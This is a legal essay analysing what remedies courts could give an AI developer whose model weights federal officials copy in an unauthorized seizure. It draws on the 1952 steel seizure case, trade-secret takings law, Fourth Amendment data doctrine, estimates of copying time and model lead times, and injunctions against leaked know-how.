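# Seizure of AI model weights: why copying cannot be undone and what courts can do about it

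## The 1952 steel seizure and the return of the mills

Model weights are the numbers, produced by training and stored as computer files, that make an AI model work. Developers of the most capable models mostly keep their weights secret, since anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer. Federal officials might copy the weights in an unauthorized seizure, meaning a taking of control that neither a statute nor the Constitution permits. The developer could then sue and might well win, but it is much less clear what remedy it would get. The ordinary remedy for a wrongful taking is to give the thing back, but a developer whose weights officials have copied still has its weights. It has lost exclusivity, meaning it is no longer the only one who holds them. The officials may also have picked up know-how that a judge cannot order them to forget. Know-how is what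 people understand about making and running a model, whether or not anyone has written it down.

The best-known American case on an unauthorized seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 2, 1952. Lawyers remember it for the limits it set on presidential power, but it also provided an effective remedy. The owners had their mills back 55 days after President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills. The remedy worked in large part because of how the government had taken the mills.

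### A seizure carried out by telegram

The seizure grew out of a wage dispute during the Korean War. The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951, and the union put off its strike while a federal board studied the dispute. In March the union accepted the board's recommendations and the companies rejected them, so the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. By the evening of April 8 the mills were closing and crews were banking the fires, according to the government's *Brief for Petitioner* in the Supreme Court.

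A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Truman relied on his general powers as President and Commander in Chief, not on a particular statute. The U.S. Supreme Court (1952) later pointed out that two statutes did allow a President to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers dismissed the procedure in one of the two, the Defense Production Act of 1950, as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Officials who find the lawful procedure too slow have a reason to act first and argue afterwards. With steel mills, a court could still undo the seizure by returning them to their owners.

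Little changed inside the plants, as Sawyer's telegram to each company president shows (U.S. Supreme Court, *Transcript of Record*, 1952). In it, Sawyer took possession as of midnight and appointed the president "Operating Manager for the United States" of his own company. Officers and employees were to continue their usual duties, and production and distribution were to go on as before. Each president had to fly the American flag, post a notice that the United States had taken possession, and keep the accounts for the period of government operation separate.

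On paper, Sawyer's Order No. 1 took possession of all real and personal property, franchises, rights, funds and other assets that the companies used in running the plants. But under the same order the companies went on collecting and spending money in their own names, and they could pay dividends and interest as before. Truman's executive order required Sawyer to return each plant to the company that had held it when he judged that government possession was no longer necessary.

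### The refused restraining order

The companies' lawyers went to court the same night and asked for a temporary restraining order, which lasts only days and can be issued before a full hearing on interim relief. Judge Bastian of the federal District Court in Washington would not act until the government had been notified. A colleague heard both sides at eleven the next morning.

That colleague, Holtzoff (1952), refused the order the same day in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He reasoned that an injunction against Sawyer would in substance be one against the President, which a court should not issue without some vital reason. He found none, because the companies' own presidents and managers were still running the mills. The companies feared that the government would later displace them or take over labor relations, but Holtzoff wrote that they could apply again if that happened.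 He also thought they could sue for damages whether or not the seizure was legal.

The owners had lost legal control of the mills but stayed in their posts. This arrangement would make the mills easy to return, but on the first day it counted against the owners. To Holtzoff, their situation did not look like irreparable harm, which is harm that no remedy available at the end of the case would adequately repair.

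The companies had also sworn to less visible harms. Walter Watson, first vice-president of Youngstown Sheet and Tube, stated in an affidavit that Sawyer's agents now had access to the company's many trade secrets and might reveal them to competitors. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Herman Spoerer, the company's director of industrial relations, was more worried about wages, because Sawyer had let it be known that he would soon order an increase. Spoerer said that the company could not recover the money from its employees and that Sawyer could never personally pay a judgment that large. He also said that even after the mills were returned, no company could in practice go back to the old wage rates.

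Watson's fear most closely resembles the problem of copied model weights. The government's lawyers listed it in the *Brief for Petitioner* among the harms that the companies claimed, but neither Holtzoff nor any of the later majorities discussed it. Spoerer's argument about wages, however, shaped the most interesting order in the case.

### Judge Pine's injunction

Talks between the union and the companies failed on April 15, and another attempt by Sawyer failed three days later. He then said publicly that he should start considering what terms of employment to set. Holtzoff had told the companies to come back if the threat to labor relations became real, and it now had.

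The steel companies asked for preliminary injunctions, which bind a party until the court decides the case. Under the modern test, which the Supreme Court stated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 2008, the party asking for one must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships tips in its favor, and that the injunction is in the public interest. Judges in 1952 weighed much the same factors but did not follow as fixed a list.

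In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Pine (1952) heard two days of argument and ruled for the companies on April 29. He found nothing in the Constitution or any statute that allowed the seizure. He took one sentence to find the damage irreparable, "without burdening this opinion with a recital of facts". He doubted that he needed to balance the harms once he had concluded that the seizure was illegal, but he did so and found that the balance favored the companies. The government had warned that an injunction would cause a crippling strike. Pine answered that Congress had provided a procedure for exactly such strikes in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, and that nobody had tried it yet.

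At the hearing, United States Steel narrowed its request to a standstill order, an interim order that would leave Sawyer in possession but stop him from changing the terms of employment. Pine refused because such an order would imply that the seizure might be valid, and he had just held that it was not. He also reasoned that an injunction should preserve the state of affairs from before the wrongful act, whereas U.S. Steel was asking him to preserve the one the act had produced. He let the company return to its original motion and granted it the same injunction as the other companies.

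His objection is good where a court can still restore the earlier situation, but weaker if the injunction may be suspended within hours, as this one was.

### The stay and the condition of May 3

The union called a strike as soon as it heard of Pine's decision. Pine signed the formal orders on April 30, and the Court of Appeals stayed them the same day. A stay suspends another court's order, usually while an appeal is heard. The current test comes from the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Nken v. Holder*. A court asks whether the party seeking the stay has made a strong showing that it is likely to win the appeal, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. Courts give the most weight to the first two questions.

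The nine judges split five to four. *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co. et al. and Nine Other Cases* (Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues, 1952) gave the majority's reasons on May 2. The majority saw "at least a serious question" whether Pine was right about the law, which is a lower standard than *Nken* now requires. They weighed defense officials' sworn statements that steel production was vital to national security against only the possibility that the companies "may suffer monetary loss", which the government had conceded it would have to make good. If the harm to the owner is only money, the public interest almost always outweighs it. The companies had also asked for a condition on the stay to protect them from irreparable injury in the meantime. The court refused on May 1, with the same four judges dissenting.

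With Pine's injunction suspended, Sawyer was free to set new wages, and Spoerer's irreversible harm could have happened before any higher court reviewed the case. On Saturday, May 3, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case without waiting for the Court of Appeals to decide the appeal. It also issued its own stay, which let the government keep the mills, but it added a proviso that Sawyer "take no action to change any term or condition of employment" while the stay lasted, unless the companies and the union agreed on the change. The proviso appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

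The proviso was in effect an early standstill order, close to what U.S. Steel had asked Pine for. It gave the owners very little compared with Pine's injunction, since Sawyer kept possession of the plants and the flags stayed up. It forbade only the step that a later ruling could not undo. The danger was real, because Truman had called both sides to the White House that same day and, by his own later account, told them that neither would like the wages and conditions the government would set. The order was also easy to police, because a pay rise for steelworkers across the country would be public and one official would have had to announce it.

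Justices Burton and Frankfurter agreed to the terms of the stay but would have let the Court of Appeals hear the case first. Burton wrote that a sound result mattered more than a fast one, and that little time would be lost. But his approach would have left the owners without the proviso, because the Court of Appeals' stay carried no condition. That stay would have remained in force until that court ordered otherwise, and Sawyer could have changed wages in the meantime.

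The White House talks collapsed on Sunday afternoon. If they had succeeded, the Supreme Court might never have ruled on the seizure. Truman (1952) had told Congress on April 9 that he wanted a settlement so that the mills could go back to their owners as soon as possible. Their return could have made the case moot, meaning that a court could no longer grant any effective relief.

### Why the Court did not wait for a trial

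The Supreme Court set argument for May 12 and ruled three weeks later. Six justices voted to uphold Pine's injunction and three dissented. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, first had to explain why it was deciding the question of the President's powers. The case had gone no further than a preliminary injunction, and judges customarily avoid constitutional questions if they can decide a case on narrower grounds.

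More narrowly, the government argued that the companies didn't need an injunction because, if the seizure proved unlawful, they could recover full compensation in the Court of Claims, which then heard claims for money against the United States. Black gave two answers to this argument.

The first was that the companies might not be able to recover compensation. Earlier decisions had, in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court, "cast doubt on the right to recover" for property that officials took unlawfully. Pine had explained that if no statute authorizes an officer to take property, the taking is not the act of the government, and the government does not owe payment for it. By that reasoning, the more clearly illegal a seizure is, the weaker the owner's claim for compensation. The government's lawyers had promised three times not to contest the jurisdiction of the Court of Claims, but this evidently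 did not satisfy Black. He found the doubt sufficient without holding that the companies would recover nothing, and he cited one decision that supported recovery.

Black's second answer was that government operation of going businesses was bound to cause present and future damage that would be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement". He did not itemize the damage or call it permanent. He argued that nobody could reliably price it afterwards, which is easier to show than that the harm can never be undone. Frankfurter, in a separate opinion, likewise spoke of consequences that "cannot be translated into dollars and cents".

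It also helped that a trial had little left to establish. The government described its own affidavits about the emergency as uncontroverted, and Pine had written that no evidence at a trial could change his legal conclusion. The dispute was over whether the President had the power to seize the mills, and the lawyers had already argued that in full. The government had also opposed speeding up the trial, so waiting for one would have left it in possession of the mills for more weeks while its right to them was in question.

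### How the mills went back

Truman returned the mills by a letter, printed in Time, directing Sawyer "to take appropriate steps to relinquish immediately possession" of the plants, facilities and other property. Little else was needed. The company presidents had stayed in their posts while managing the mills for the United States, the plants had not moved, and the money had remained in the companies' own accounts. Because the companies and the union had agreed on nothing, the proviso of May 3 had kept Sawyer from imposing a wage scale that the owners would have inherited.

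The union struck on the day of the ruling, and most of the industry shut down. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*, Truman (1952) asked on June 10 for a law that would let him seize the mills again. The Senate rejected the proposal 47 to 32, rejected two other seizure bills, and voted 49 to 30 to request that he use the Taft-Hartley Act. According to Wikipedia's *1952 steel strike*, the strike lasted 53 days and ended on July 24. The strike doesn't count against the remedy, because the companies had sued to regain control of their mills and their side of the bargaining, including the risk of a strike, and they got both.

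The remedy might not work as well for model weights. Only one party can run a steel mill at a time, so when Sawyer gave up possession, he kept nothing from the seizure except whatever his agents had read in the files. Frankfurter noted that Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916 and had limited the power, often by restricting how long the government could stay. He expressly left open whether a President might seize property without a statute for a short, fixed period that would end automatically unless Congress approved. Such time limits help a mill's owner because a short seizure does less harm than a long one, but they might not help a developer, because officials who hold its computers for a few days may have time to copy everything they want.

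If those officials then returned the computers as promptly as Sawyer returned the mills, the developer would have all its property back, but the government would still have the model. No court has yet ruled on a government seizure of model weights, so it is unclear whether this would count as a return and, if not, what a judge could order instead and how early the order would have to come.

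## What a copy of model weights takes from the owner

If a developer complains about copying, the government can reply that the developer has lost nothing that a court needs to give back. The steel companies could not run their mills for themselves during the seizure, but the developer can still run the model, sell access to it and train the next one. Nothing on its own computers has changed. Economists call goods like model weights nonrivalrous, because one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else.

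### The right to keep others out

The best answer comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a Supreme Court case about pesticide data. To register its products, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental studies that had cost it more than $23.6 million. A federal statute let the agency rely on the studies when reviewing competitors' applications, and also let it publish many of the studies. Monsanto kept the studies and could go on using them.

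The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Court held that this protection covers trade secrets to the extent that state law recognizes them as property. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that keeping other people out is "central to the very definition of the property interest" in a trade secret. An owner loses that interest once others have the data or are allowed to use them. He called it "irrelevant" that the data were still useful to Monsanto, because their economic value lay in the advantage Monsanto had over its competitors "by virtue of its exclusive access to the data".

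Secret model weights seem to fit this reasoning. The Court used a definition of trade secrets that includes any "compilation of information" that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. A competitor with a copy of the weights could sell the same service without paying for the training. Courts have already applied the passage to computer files. *Federal Circuit Awards Preliminary Injunction in Trade-Secret Suit Against Former Employees* (Paul, Kacedon and MacKichan, 2013) describes an appeals court quoting it in a case about a spreadsheet and other documents that had reached a competitor.

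But *Monsanto* helps a developer less than those quotations suggest. In a footnote, the Court stressed that the advantage over competitors is what counts. If publishing the data showed that a pesticide had harmful side effects and customers stopped buying it, the lost profits would not be a taking. By the same reasoning, a developer probably could not claim for sales lost because officials examined its weights and announced that the model was dangerous. And if officials keep the copy to themselves, no competitor has gained anything yet. Blackmun's words about "others" using the data are broad enough to include the government, but the case was about uses that would help Monsanto's competitors. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, wanted to treat use inside the agency separately from publication, partly because internal use would not affect Monsanto's position in foreign markets.

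The Court also asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected. It found a possible taking only for studies submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the statute promised to keep designated trade secrets confidential. Monsanto submitted later studies knowing the terms. No one had promised confidentiality for the earlier studies, and the Court thought a company in a heavily regulated industry should have foreseen that the government might come to favor disclosure.

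A developer whose weights officials copy without its consent has accepted no terms, which puts it in a better position than Monsanto was in after 1978. If it had given the weights to an agency for testing, its claim would depend on what the agency had promised. The government might argue that AI developers should by now expect official interest in their weights. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their model weights, among other things, in an order that the government has since rescinded (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). But requiring companies to report on their weights is very different from warning them that officials may take the weights.

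### Seizure, taking and possession

A developer could challenge the copying under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, or under the Fifth Amendment's rule on takings. It could also argue, as the steel companies did, that the President had no power to order the copying. The copying can be unlawful on one of these grounds and not on the others.

The law is least settled on whether copying is a "seizure". The Supreme Court defines a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possessory interests, roughly their interest in holding and controlling it. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer searching an apartment suspected that a stereo was stolen, so he moved it and wrote down its serial numbers. The Court held that writing down the numbers was not a seizure because it did not interfere with the occupant's possession of the stereo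 or the numbers. In 2001, a federal trial court applied the same reasoning to a suspect's files, which FBI agents had downloaded from a server in Russia. It found no seizure because the files were still intact and the suspect could still open them. *Redefining Possessory Interests* (Taticchi, 2010) criticizes the many courts that had reasoned this way.

The law professor Orin Kerr once accepted this reasoning too. *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (Kerr, 2010) explains why he changed his mind. The officer in *Hicks* wrote down numbers he had already seen, so the note only helped him remember them. An agent who copies a hard drive gives the government control of data that nobody in the government has seen. That "freezes" the data for later use, much as carrying off a box of papers would, so Kerr would call it a seizure. He thinks data should count as seized when a person loses exclusive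 rights to it, even if that person still has a working copy.

Tokson (2026) disagrees in *Fourth Amendment Law by Analogy*, arguing that copying takes nothing away and that Kerr's line is hard to draw, because an officer may skim a document or read it without understanding it. These objections are good for emails or photographs but weaker for model weights. Nobody learns what weights can do by reading them, so officials who copy them have almost never observed them in Kerr's sense. The argument that copying takes nothing away is also weak when the data's value depends on exclusivity. Even *Digital Duplications and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), a *Harvard Law Review* note arguing that "seizure" is the wrong word for most copying, excepts certain trade secrets from its claim that digital data are nonrivalrous.

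Tokson says that courts have largely not ruled on the question, but a few decisions favor the owner. In *United States v. Ganias* (2014), three federal appeals judges held that the government had seized an accountant's files by keeping copies of them for two and a half years, because he was entitled to "exclusive control" over them. The full court later reheard the case and decided it on the agents' good faith instead. In December 2025 a federal court in Washington ruled on similar facts in *Richman v. United States*. The government had kept the FBI's complete copy of a law professor's computer, along with material from his online accounts, for years after the relevant investigation closed. The court called this "an ongoing unreasonable seizure" and ordered the government to return the files.

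The label matters because a seizure lasts as long as officials keep the copy, whereas a search ends when they stop looking. A developer that could complain only of a search would therefore have a weaker case for getting the copy back. It could probably make at least that complaint, since officials who go through a company's private computers are searching them, whatever a court calls the copying. The Supreme Court has also read "search" broadly for digital data. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), it held in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they use a particular kind of warrant to obtain cell phone location data. But the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government would surely argue that national security made its actions reasonable.

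Under the Fifth Amendment, a developer would probably rely on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) as well as *Monsanto*. In *Cedar Point*, California had let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this appropriated the growers' right to exclude people and was therefore a taking in itself, however short the visits. In *Monsanto*, the Court applied a test with several factors and decided the question on the company's expectations. A developer would prefer *Cedar Point*'s simpler rule, and could argue that copying its weights takes away the right to exclude more thoroughly than a few hours of visits do. But *Cedar Point* was about physical entry onto land, and courts might not extend it to information. A developer that won on this ground would also normally receive money rather than an order requiring the government to stop.

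The steel companies won without relying on either amendment, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to issue his order. The ruling didn't depend on how much the owners had lost, so a developer could make the same argument even if a court decided that copying is neither a seizure nor a taking. The government would reply that it hadn't taken possession of anything. That reply seems weak, because the President needs authority for any order to copy the weights, but no court has tested the reply.

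Officials can also demand a great deal without taking the weights. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein considered that the Pentagon might then demand Claude without the contract's limits on its use, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. Neither demand would in itself give officials a copy of the weights.

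### From a sealed copy to publication

How much a court can restore depends on what officials have done with the copy. If they have sealed it and nobody has run the model, a court can restore almost everything by ordering them to return or delete it, which makes the developer the only holder of the weights again. The court in *Richman v. United States* ordered something close to this. The government had to return the files and certify that it had kept no other copies, but it could first deposit one sealed copy with another federal court in case it later obtained a warrant.

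In the meantime, the harm to the developer is mostly risk, but Richman's case shows that the risk is real. One of the warrants in that case required the government to seal any material outside the warrant's scope. The investigation ended in 2021 without charges. In September 2025, an FBI agent working on a different investigation went through a disc containing a full extraction of data from two of Richman's devices, without a new warrant. The court took this as showing that the government had no effective safeguards against unlawful access to the copies.

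A court can order officials to stop using the model, but it cannot take back the work the model has already done for them. The developer's losses include the fee the government would otherwise have paid, which is fairly easy to price, and control over how the model is used, which is harder to price. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A supplier that runs its own model can withdraw access from a customer who breaks such terms, but officials with their own copy could ignore the terms, and the developer might never find out.

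Officials could also use the copy to make derivative models, by training it further, merging it with other models, or training a new model on its outputs. The government could try to do the retraining itself, without forcing Anthropic's engineers to do it. Derivatives would still work after the original copy was deleted, so a court order would have to cover them too, and somebody would have to find them. The temporary order in *Richman* covered materials "obtained, extracted, or derived" from the files, but the final one covered only materials "directly obtained or extracted" from them. A model trained on another model's outputs could easily fall outside the narrower phrase.

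Even if a court identified every derivative, it would still have to decide what to do with a model that also contained the government's own data and work. Deleting it would destroy that contribution. Giving it to the developer would hand over something the developer never had, possibly including classified information.

If the government shares the weights, the court also has to deal with outsiders, some of whom may be beyond its reach. Contractors who have promised secrecy do less damage than rivals. Under *Monsanto*, owners lose their property right in a secret when they disclose it to people with no obligation to keep it, so the right probably survives disclosure to contractors bound to secrecy. A competitor that used the weights to improve its own technology would cause the harm described in the *Monsanto* footnote. A judge might make the competitor return the files, but it would still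 have the customers it had won and might have built what it learned into its own models.

After a leak or publication, a court can restore almost nothing. Strangers in many countries may have copies, and information that is public knowledge cannot be a trade secret. The trial judge in *Monsanto* described published data as "permanently committed to the public domain and thus effectively destroyed". The developer has lost exclusive control of its weights, although the government would point out that it still has them. The public may also be harmed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warned that if somebody leaks or steals the weights of a powerful system, the government may find it much harder to respond to the danger.

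Even if officials intend to keep a copy sealed, a thief who breaks into the government's storage can make it public overnight. The developer has no say in how well the government guards it.

### How long copying takes

The time depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection. To find the size, one multiplies the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights, by the number of bytes that each takes up. A byte is eight bits, and engineers measure network speeds in bits per second, so:

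copying time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, which is closer to the speed of a home internet connection.

Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, but open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has three trillion (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion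 (listing linked in Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). At one byte per parameter, the times are as follows.

| Model | Parameters | 10 gigabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round example | 1 trillion | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 10 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 37 minutes | 62 hours | 26 days |
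| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 40 minutes | 67 hours | 28 days |

Developers also store weights at two bytes per parameter, which doubles these times, or at half a byte, which halves them. The round-number example is therefore the right order of magnitude for current models but a bit low for the largest.

The slowest column shows what a developer can gain by limiting outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold its weights. Those machines mostly send out text, and three terabytes is roughly a billion pages of it. A developer can therefore set a limit that leaves room for customers' answers but makes copying the weights take days or weeks, which gives its staff time to notice. A very busy service needs a higher limit, which weakens the protection.

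Such limits defend against thieves who come in over the network, but they would do much less against officials who control the building. Sawyer appointed the steel companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government, and the government could similarly appoint a developer's managers and instruct them to lift the limit. Officials could also copy the files onto portable drives and carry them out, which would bypass the limit entirely.

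### How long a developer's lead lasts

Trade secrets in pesticides keep their value for a long time. A pesticide could take 14 to 22 years to develop, and the statute in *Monsanto* gave companies ten years of exclusive use of their data on new active ingredients. The leading AI models lose their advantage much faster, because competitors soon train models that are just as good.

Raschka measured how many days major open-weight models were behind closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparing models over time, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, they were 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and nobody had released a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo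 was 177 days behind.

Other measures give different results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities, while its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post from May 2026, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when the model launched in October, it trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index and outscored Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer's lead over models that anyone can download is probably a few months or more, but it is hard to say how many.

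If an equally capable model will soon be free to download, the developer was going to lose most of its exclusivity anyway, so not all of the harm is permanent. This point helps the government, but a rival with a copy could shorten the developer's lead further by training its own models on the copy's outputs.

The short lead also makes delay much more harmful than it was for the steel companies, whose mills were worth about as much after 55 days as before. Suppose officials had copied Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, and a court had made them delete the copy 55 days later. Anthropic would have regained exclusivity nine days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

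That example uses the shortest estimated gap and wrongly treats models with equal scores as having equal commercial value. Customers may have other reasons to stay with a closed model. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Officials with access to a developer's systems could copy those unreleased models too, and the developer would lose exclusivity over them before making any sales.

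## Know-how that officials and rivals have learned

Even if officials delete every copied file on a court's orders, they will remember what they saw. During a seizure, officials and contractors may read a developer's documents, watch its engineers work and ask them questions. Watson worried about this in 1952, when Sawyer's agents had access to Youngstown's trade secrets. Forty years later, in a case about tapes that tax officials had obtained, the Supreme Court acknowledged that courts cannot take back what officials have learned. Courts can still restrict what people do with their knowledge, as they have often done with employees who leave for a competitor.

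### Written secrets and tacit knowledge

Some of a developer's know-how is written down in its files, which contain code, training recipes (the settings and steps for a training run), data mixtures (the proportions of different kinds of training data) and records of experiments, including failed ones. A court can order officials to return these files, much as it can with weights. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced engineer may sense that a training run is going wrong well before being able to explain why.

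The blogger jhallard, who draws on a few years of technical work at a leading AI company, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that nobody has a fixed recipe for a better model. Researchers choose some settings on a hunch, bet that trends from small experiments will hold in large ones, and sometimes have to work out why a training run disappointed. By this account, a handful of people can separate a leading company from an average one. Some of the knowledge also seems to belong to teams, because Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at enormous cost and still had not caught up by early 2026. This is one person's opinion, and Meta may have lagged for other reasons.

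Officials who spent a few weeks inside a company would probably learn its findings much faster than its skills. In a few meetings, someone with a technical background could find out how large the models are, which data helped, which ideas failed and what the company plans to try next. These facts are easy to remember and could save a rival months of experiments. For example, jhallard thinks OpenAI's early investment in reasoning models still shows in its results on math and science. A visitor could have heard in one conversation that the approach was working. Learning to manage a large training run would take far longer. A contractor who already builds models elsewhere would pick up much more than an auditor would.

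### Inevitable disclosure

Courts can forbid the threatened misuse of a trade secret as well as actual misuse, but they usually want more evidence than someone's knowledge of the secret. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Equitable Remedies in Trade Secret Litigation* (2022), a guide by specialists, explains that the federal trade-secret statute does not let a court restrict someone's employment simply because of what that person knows. Judges look for signs of bad faith. In *Waymo v. Uber* (2017), an engineer had downloaded 14,000 files before leaving Waymo and had then become head of Uber's driverless car program, so the judge restricted his work there. Judges also consider what a person could plausibly remember. A New York judge declined to restrict a former employee after specialists had dealt with the 50,000 files he had, because he could hardly have memorized gigabytes of data.

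Some courts have gone further under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, barring a person from a new job that would inevitably mean relying on a former employer's secrets, even unintentionally. The leading case is *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and knew its pricing and marketing plans for 1995. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, whose Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's sports drink. PepsiCo argued that Redmond could not help using what he knew when he made decisions about Gatorade. It did not claim that Quaker had stolen a formula or a list of distributors. The trial judge agreed that Redmond would rely on PepsiCo's secrets unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

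The judge barred Redmond from the job through May 1995 and from ever using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets, and a federal appeals court upheld the order. Redmond's dishonesty counted heavily against him. He had told colleagues he was still considering Quaker's offer after he had accepted it. The trial judge concluded that Redmond could not be trusted where his word would be the only practical check.

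Critics object that an order like this gives the employer a noncompete agreement that the employee never signed. Redmond had signed a confidentiality agreement, which is a much smaller promise. California's courts rejected the doctrine in 2002, although they still forbid threatened misuse. The Sedona Conference prefers to ask whether the evidence shows a real threat rather than argue over labels.

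A developer could try PepsiCo's argument against an official who spent a month inside the company and then advised the Pentagon on a rival's model. The developer's case would be stronger in one respect, because PepsiCo had given Redmond its secrets willingly. Judges are especially reluctant to infer a threat when the defendant first obtained the secrets properly, and officials who took part in an unauthorized seizure would not have obtained them properly.

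The rest of the argument is hard to apply to an agency. Redmond was going to work for a direct competitor, whereas an agency that keeps the know-how to itself has no competing product. The developer might also have no evidence that the officials lied, and a judge would probably start by accepting their assurances. A court that issued an order would also be telling the executive branch which of its staff may work on national security. Holtzoff hesitated to restrain even Sawyer because he saw that as restraining the President. The doctrine fits best when an official leaves the government to work for a rival, but California law would not support an order if the job were there.

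### Taking away the head start

A court can also accept that a competitor has learned a secret, but stop it from profiting from the secret for as long as it would have needed to develop the same thing independently. Lawyers call this a head-start injunction. In *Lamb-Weston, Inc. v. McCain Foods, Ltd.* (1991), the Ninth Circuit upheld one over a spiral blade that Lamb-Weston had developed for cutting curly french fries. McCain had hired the contractor who made Lamb-Weston's blades to make one for it while he was still working for Lamb-Weston. A former Lamb-Weston employee had also allegedly given McCain a confidential patent application.

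A magistrate judge barred McCain from making or selling fries with the technology for eight months. The bar on sales applied worldwide, although Lamb-Weston sold in only some countries. The appeals court upheld the order because it would put McCain where it would have been without the breach of confidence. The magistrate judge had made no explicit finding on how long McCain would have needed to develop the technology on its own. The appeals court accepted eight months on the evidence but, according to the Sedona Conference, said that specific findings were preferable.

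If a rival would have matched a developer's model in four months, but leaked know-how let it do so in one, the court's bar on the rival should last three months. Bars in some other industries are much longer (a Delaware court once kept a vaccine off the market for three years). With a bar this short, a developer that waited for a trial would probably get its order too late. The length is also hard to calculate, since several companies may be working on the same idea and the rival will say it had almost worked it out itself.

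A ban on sales might not be enough either. As jhallard explains, a better coding model speeds up a company's own research and so helps it build the next model. A rival barred from selling its improved model for three months would still gain from using it internally, so the order would have to cover internal use too.

The calculation barely works against an agency. A ban on sales has no effect on an agency that sells nothing, and the agency may never have planned to build its own model. If it would never have acquired the know-how independently, the head start has no natural end. Some courts respond to an unclear period with an indefinite order and leave the defendant to ask for its removal later, but a judge would be reluctant to do that to a defense program. The government could also argue that it would soon have bought something equivalent from another company.

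Contractors are easier to deal with. The Ninth Circuit observed that someone developing the same technology for two clients would find it hard not to use knowledge from the first project in the second. The same is true of a contractor who works on a seized model for the government and on another model for a rival. A judge could bar the rival from using the contractor's work for a set period without interfering with the agency.

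### Keeping exposed staff away

A judge who does not want to stop a project can instead keep the people who know the secrets away from it. In clean-room development, engineers who have never seen the secrets build the product using only permitted materials. The Sedona Conference describes a 2018 case, *Ecimos v. Carrier*, in which a federal court in Tennessee appointed a special master to oversee the clean-room development of a new database. A special master is an outsider who supervises part of a case for the judge. A court could similarly make an agency list everyone who had learned the developer's secrets, and keep those people away from rivals' projects and from any government effort to build a model.

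This is probably the most practical order against an agency, because the agency can keep working. But it depends on a complete list, and know-how can spread through briefings and memos before anybody sues. The government may also have few people who understand the most capable models, and it will want them to evaluate every company's systems. If the work is classified, the developer may be unable to check whether anyone is obeying the order. The Sedona Conference treats extensive monitoring as an exception even in disputes between private companies.

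Courts sometimes decide that no separation will work because the defendant cannot unlearn the process. In 2011 a Massachusetts court ordered a company to dismantle a plant that incorporated trade secrets and halted its production for five years, the time the secrets' owner had needed to develop them. A judge seems unlikely to do the same to a military AI program.

### The German chemical patents

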